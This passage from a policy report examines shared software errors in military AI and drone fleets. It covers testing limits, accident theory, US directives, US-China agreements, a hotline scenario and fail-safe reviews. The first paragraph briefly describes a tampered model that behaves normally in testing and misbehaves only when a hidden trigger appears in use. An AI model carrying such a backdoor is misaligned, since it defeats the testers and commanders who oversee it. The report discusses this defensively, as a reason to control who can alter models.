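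Running more trials reveals little about a trigger that the tests leave out. A fighter could fly 30,000 times over Nevada without revealing a fault that appears only at the international date line. If 5% of wartime situations include something missing from the tests, the weapon might fail in all of them, so its true failure rate could exceed 5% despite a perfect test record. Someone may also hide a trigger deliberately. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a policy institute, warns that a tampered model can behave normally in testing and misbehave only when the trigger appears in use. Random tests will almost never find such a trigger, so the force also has to control who can alter the model.

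An update can introduce new faults, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts with each version. Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 new trials, but it can include only the conditions its programmers thought of.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems implies that some flaws will survive any testing. His main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells:

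1. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and caused it to shut off two cooling pumps.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core stayed hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open. Its warning light failed as well.

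All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve. The relief valve was itself a safety device, and it let a third of the cooling water escape. Halts, timers and extra sensors also add parts that can fail, so an assessor should ask what each would do if it failed.

Perrow also thought that organisations could not manage such systems perfectly. As Ding summarises his argument in *Machine Failing*, failures that spread fast require central authority, but complicated failures require decisions by people on the spot who understand the system, and no organisation can fully provide both.

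Researchers on "high reliability organisations" disagree. They studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite their dangerous, complex equipment. They credit the crews' habits of deferring to whoever knows most, learning from small failures, and shifting authority between commanders and people on the spot as needed. These records are good evidence that accidents can be rare, but the crews have long experience with their equipment, while an AI system may change with every update. One organisation's habits may not protect its neighbours either. The Gettysburg was escorting a carrier when it fired on two of the carrier's jets.

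Ding argues that both schools start too late, after the equipment is in use. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that found that 70–90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding wants operators to try software from the start and keep sending back corrections. His best example of success is the software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. One success and three accidents give only limited support to a general theory, but the cases include faults that better crew discipline would not have removed.

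Frequent corrections conflict with the advice on testing and staged updates, because each new version needs fresh trials and could spread a fault. A force could reduce this conflict by revising software quickly while soldiers test it on unarmed units, and more slowly once the units are armed.

Perrow called accidents in some systems "inevitable" but did not say whether to expect one next year or in a thousand years, so a good safety record cannot refute him. The Navy's record and Ding's cases are more useful for judging how far a force can lower the accident rate. Perrow accepted that trying harder to reduce failures "will help a great deal", but thought that some systems would remain so dangerous that people must live with the risk, shut them down or redesign them radically. A fleet whose first mistaken salvo could start a war belongs in that group. Better training and testing would make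 such a salvo less likely, but making it smaller requires a change such as arming fewer weapons at a time.

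## Setting doctrine and agreements between states

A commander can order that only five drones in a fleet of a hundred fly armed, without redesigning the drones or asking a rival's permission. Changing doctrine, the standing rules on how a force fights, is therefore one of the quickest ways to limit the effects of a shared error. But unless the two states communicate about the order, the rival will still prepare for a hundred armed drones.

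### Rules a state can adopt alone

Firing rules can treat defence and retaliation differently. A ship under missile attack may have to fire within seconds, so its commander might let a machine shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person's approval. There is usually time for a fixed pause and a person's approval before attacking the base that launched them.

Suppose that nine in ten reports of an attack are true and that a one-hour pause exposes half of the false ones. For every 100 reports, the pause would prevent five mistaken retaliations and delay 90 justified ones. It would be worthwhile if a mistaken retaliation did more than 18 times the harm of an hour's delay. A pause before bombing an airfield should pass this test, because the airfield will still be there in an hour, but a pause before attacking mobile launchers might not, since they could move or fire again. Staff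 should spend the pause looking for evidence that did not pass through the suspect program.

Limits near a rival's forces need a distance. If a drone flies at speed v, takes time t to disarm itself after something goes wrong, and carries a missile with range r, it should stay at least this far away:

v × t + r

With invented figures of 50 metres a second for ten minutes, plus 8 kilometres, the required distance is 38 kilometres. That would rule out most patrols in a strait 40 kilometres wide. If the drone disarmed itself after two minutes, the required distance would fall to 14 kilometres.

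Militaries also need a rule for intelligence, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. A military could forbid any use of force based on an AI-written report until a named officer has opened the original evidence and recorded what it was. Each report would also name the program that wrote it, so that commanders could count two reports from the same program as one source. The rule will do little if officers sign without reading the evidence, and tests of human review can reveal whether they do.

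### What American policy requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The department first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The department says the directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

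The 2023 text says that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator.

This does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no single fixed level. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can therefore comply.

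The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It would not cover the chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo, or a warning program that misled a hundred headquarters. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Horowitz and Kahn also treat decision-support systems as separate from weapons, because people decide whether to act on their recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues instead that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon system.

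CSIS has the better argument on shared errors, since one planning tool can misdirect many weapons that work perfectly. But a full weapons review of every planning tool would be slow, and most tools could never start a fight. A narrower rule might cover only tools whose output can lead to a strike without anyone checking the original evidence.

Trump's order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. An assessor should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

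Some of the memorandum's provisions could reduce shared causes of error, while others could add to them. It criticises dependence on single suppliers and calls for models from several. But it also orders national security agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models, and to make AI technologies available for multiple missions where possible, which would spread any flaw in them. Another clause requires that no company or adversary be able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should prevent surprise updates, but an approved but faulty update would still reach every copy.

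According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires suppliers to accept that the military may put their models to "any lawful use". The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. A supplier's restriction is a poor substitute for doctrine, because it applies only to that supplier's models.

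Congress may write more of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill, still a draft in October, would require every covered system to have a means of intervention or termination and to record how it selected targets. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The database could be the most useful provision for shared errors, because a strange reading from one drone could prompt a search for the same flaw in the others. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets.

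The Pentagon may not have enough people to enforce such rules. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill gives new duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any rewrite of the directive that would shorten testing or reduce human judgement.

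The schedule for fielding the weapons is tight. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for uncrewed forces is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A single headquarters could give every drone unit the same firing rule, whether that rule is cautious or badly written.

### What China and Russia have said

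China's 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for a ban on "unacceptable" ones. It describes these as lethal, free of human control throughout an attack, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If the ban applies only to weapons with all these features, a fleet with a stop button would not be covered, even if every unit had the same flaw.

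Russia has resisted international rules. It was one of three states to vote against General Assembly resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons in December 2024, while 166 voted in favour. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have said they will not bring AI into key nuclear decisions. He does not include Russia. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin spoke of developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, though experts disagree about whether it exists.

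Horowitz's explanation for such differences is that a state has more reason to automate if it doubts that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because it fears losing the chance to respond. This would make Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan more willing than the United States to take risks with AI. The theory is plausible, but he says there is little evidence to test it.

Published policy reveals little about the rules that crews follow. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. A Chinese officer watching an American drone would therefore not know whether anyone had examined its software.

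### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement works

States can reduce this uncertainty with confidence-building measures, such as notification, hotlines and codes of conduct. A much-cited model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of harassment and some collisions between their ships and aircraft. Its main provisions are:

- Ships watching the other side's vessels keep a safe distance and do not hinder them.
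- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Ships signal what they are about to do, using agreed flags, lights and radio calls.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft.
- The two navies report collisions and other damage through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review what happened.

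The agreement does not limit how many ships either side may have. It needs no inspectors because each crew can see whether the other is keeping the rules. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

Horowitz would apply the same approach to autonomous systems, an idea he set out with Scharre in the 2021 CNAS report. States would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy and notify one another of accidents. The 2021 report also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of agreed areas. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

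Some of the 1972 rules would transfer easily. A radar can measure a drone's distance from a ship, and a camera may show where the drone's gun is pointing, but no sensor can show whether a person or a program is flying it. A coloured light could signal "autonomous mode", but a state could switch it off or use it to send a false signal. Machines would also have to recognise the other side's signals, and a flaw in that software could make a whole fleet break the agreement at once.

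### A stray drone

Suppose states A and B have such an agreement. At two in the morning, one of A's armed drones loses satellite navigation, drifts 12 kilometres into B's waters and sinks a patrol boat.

1. A's duty officer sees that the drone has left its area and calls the duty officer at B's naval headquarters, on a line that the two test every day. The officer has standing permission to do this and does not wait for a minister.
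2. A gives the drone's position, its course and the number of missiles left, says that nobody ordered the attack, and agrees that B may shoot the drone down. A does not yet guess at the cause.
3. A disarms and recalls every drone of the same type, because the others may have the same flaw. B watches on radar as they turn back.
4. B's officer checks A's account against B's own radar data and passes both to B's commanders, who observe a fixed pause before any retaliation.
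5. Within a day, A hands over the drone's recorded track and the commands it received. A keeps back its target-recognition software and the exact conditions that caused the failure.
6. At the next review meeting, A explains what it has changed, and B asks whether the same fault has appeared since.

The second step matters because a hasty explanation can destroy trust if it later has to be corrected. India first blamed the BrahMos launch on a malfunction and later on its officers. It could have said, "We did not order this and do not yet know why it happened," which would have needed no correction.

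B should not rely on A's call alone, since a state that had attacked on purpose might make the same call. Say B initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If a state would call after 90% of accidents and make a false call after 60% of attacks, the call raises the chance of an accident only to 60%. The recall is much better evidence. If it would follow 70% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, it raises the chance from there to about 95%.

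The recall is persuasive because an attacker planning a second attack would need those drones, but a state that only wanted to sink one boat and deny it would lose little by recalling them. If a recall would follow 35% of attacks, the final figure falls to 75%. B should therefore give a recall less weight when a single shot has already achieved something useful for A.

A could also guard against accusations that it had forged its records. Before any incident, it could send B a cryptographic fingerprint of the drones' software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could do the same for the drones' logs every few minutes. If A later disclosed a log, B could confirm that nobody had changed it since A sent the code. This would not prove that the log was accurate when it was recorded, or that the drone had run the declared software.

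A hotline helps only if the other side answers it. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, while the Americans called it a spy balloon and shot it down. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Some of the two governments' statements are written, but many of the others are officials' remarks. The later entries in this table come from Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) and a Voice of America report of November 2026.

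| Date | Reported agreement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written White House account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | American announcement after a summit |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Remarks by President Trump, without details |
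| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | People must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; no written statement from the talks includes it |

None of these is a treaty with inspections. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a false warning could still pass through AI on its way to the president. It also does not cover armed drones. Bessent's version would go much further, but neither government has published it, so planners should not count on it.

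The incident channel is the most relevant measure for a shared error, provided it reaches military duty officers at any hour. If "AI incidents" means cyberattacks or failures at AI companies, the two navies may still need another line. An assessor should ask which office answers on each side, what counts as an incident, and whether anyone has practised using the channel.

### The United Nations talks

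Government experts have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for a decade. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, they only recently agreed on how to characterise these weapons and still have no definition. That agreement is progress towards a treaty, but it gives commanders no rule to follow now.

States also differ on what control means. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Australia did not join the 42. Some states want a binding instrument, but the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is voluntary. Horowitz says sixty countries have endorsed it.

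Control over each drone gives little protection when one false display misleads every operator. A treaty would address this danger more directly if it limited how many drones could attack before someone had checked information from a separate source. For shared errors, such a limit may matter more than the wording under debate.

### Fail-safe reviews

A state can look for its own weaknesses without an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

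The organisation works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Like Shanahan, it argues that a promise of human control is not enough. AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, and it may speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that tests can validate them, but those assumptions may no longer hold.

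A review could trace each nuclear warning back to its sources and mark every program that handles data from more than one source. It could then feed a false attack into one of these programs, as happened by accident in November 1979, and count the command posts that still have a separate way to discover the error.

Reviews are the easiest of these measures to begin because a government can keep the findings secret. But if the findings are secret, a rival learns nothing from them and has no reason to relax. Two governments could still announce that they had completed reviews and compare general lessons without revealing particular faults.

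### Why states may refuse

Verification is the most obvious obstacle. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a state could change a drone's software minutes after they leave. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. An agreement is therefore easier to check if it limits visible behaviour. For example, a state could use radar alone to check a ban on drones of a certain type within 38 kilometres, but it would have to trust the other side to comply with a ban on armed drones in autonomous mode.

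Disclosure can also help an enemy. If A admits that fog makes its drones mistake fishing boats for missile craft, B can send fishing boats out on foggy nights. According to Senator Gallego's office, he asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed adversaries' efforts to undermine American access to foreign bases and airspace by causing or exploiting autonomous weapons incidents. Explaining a failure too precisely adds to this danger. A could wait to describe a fault until it has fixed every copy of the system, but B might then suspect A of hiding something.

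Horowitz sees a related problem with sharing safety techniques, because a safer weapon may also be more effective. He would start with measures like permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without the right code. Nobody has yet worked out the AI equivalent.

States find it harder to agree on limits to speed, because each fears losing to a faster rival. Horowitz warns that this fear could push governments towards launching nuclear weapons on warning or giving commanders advance authority to use them. But faster machines can also give leaders more time to check a warning, for example if a program detects a missile two minutes earlier. Whether they use it that way depends on doctrine, and a state can adopt a doctrine of checking first without its rival's consent.

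### Will experience and self-interest reduce the risk?

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people learn how AI behaves. At first, they trust a new technology more than it deserves. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little, as Union generals in the American Civil War did when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. With enough experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He considers the first period the most dangerous because overconfident users stop looking for errors.

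The argument is persuasive for errors that users see often. An officer who has seen a program misread a hundred radar tracks will learn when to doubt it. But if a rare trigger misleads every copy, the officer may come to trust the program after thousands of correct answers, before the trigger appears. Each major update could also return users to the first period without their noticing. Horowitz accepts that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, and the same caution seems wise for any program that many units share.

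His other main reason for optimism is that "militaries want their systems to work." They test weapons before using them, dislike losing control of them and have strong reasons not to start a nuclear war by accident. This is good evidence against the idea that governments will carelessly give a machine control of nuclear launch. It also explains why some commanders may welcome limits that no treaty could force on them.

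This evidence is weaker for cheap armed drones. The army that buys them pays for the ones that fail to hit the enemy, but some of the harm from a mistaken attack falls on the rival or on civilians. Before the war, testers had found the flaw in the Patriot that led to the loss of the Tornado, but the Army had not corrected it. An army may also judge reliability one weapon at a time, which can miss the risk that a whole fleet fails at once.

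An assessor can judge how far self-interest has made a force cautious by looking at the precautions it has spent money or time on. Examples include spare testers, a second source of information at each headquarters and regular calls to the rival's duty officer. These are better evidence of caution than a general's assurance that nobody wants an accident.
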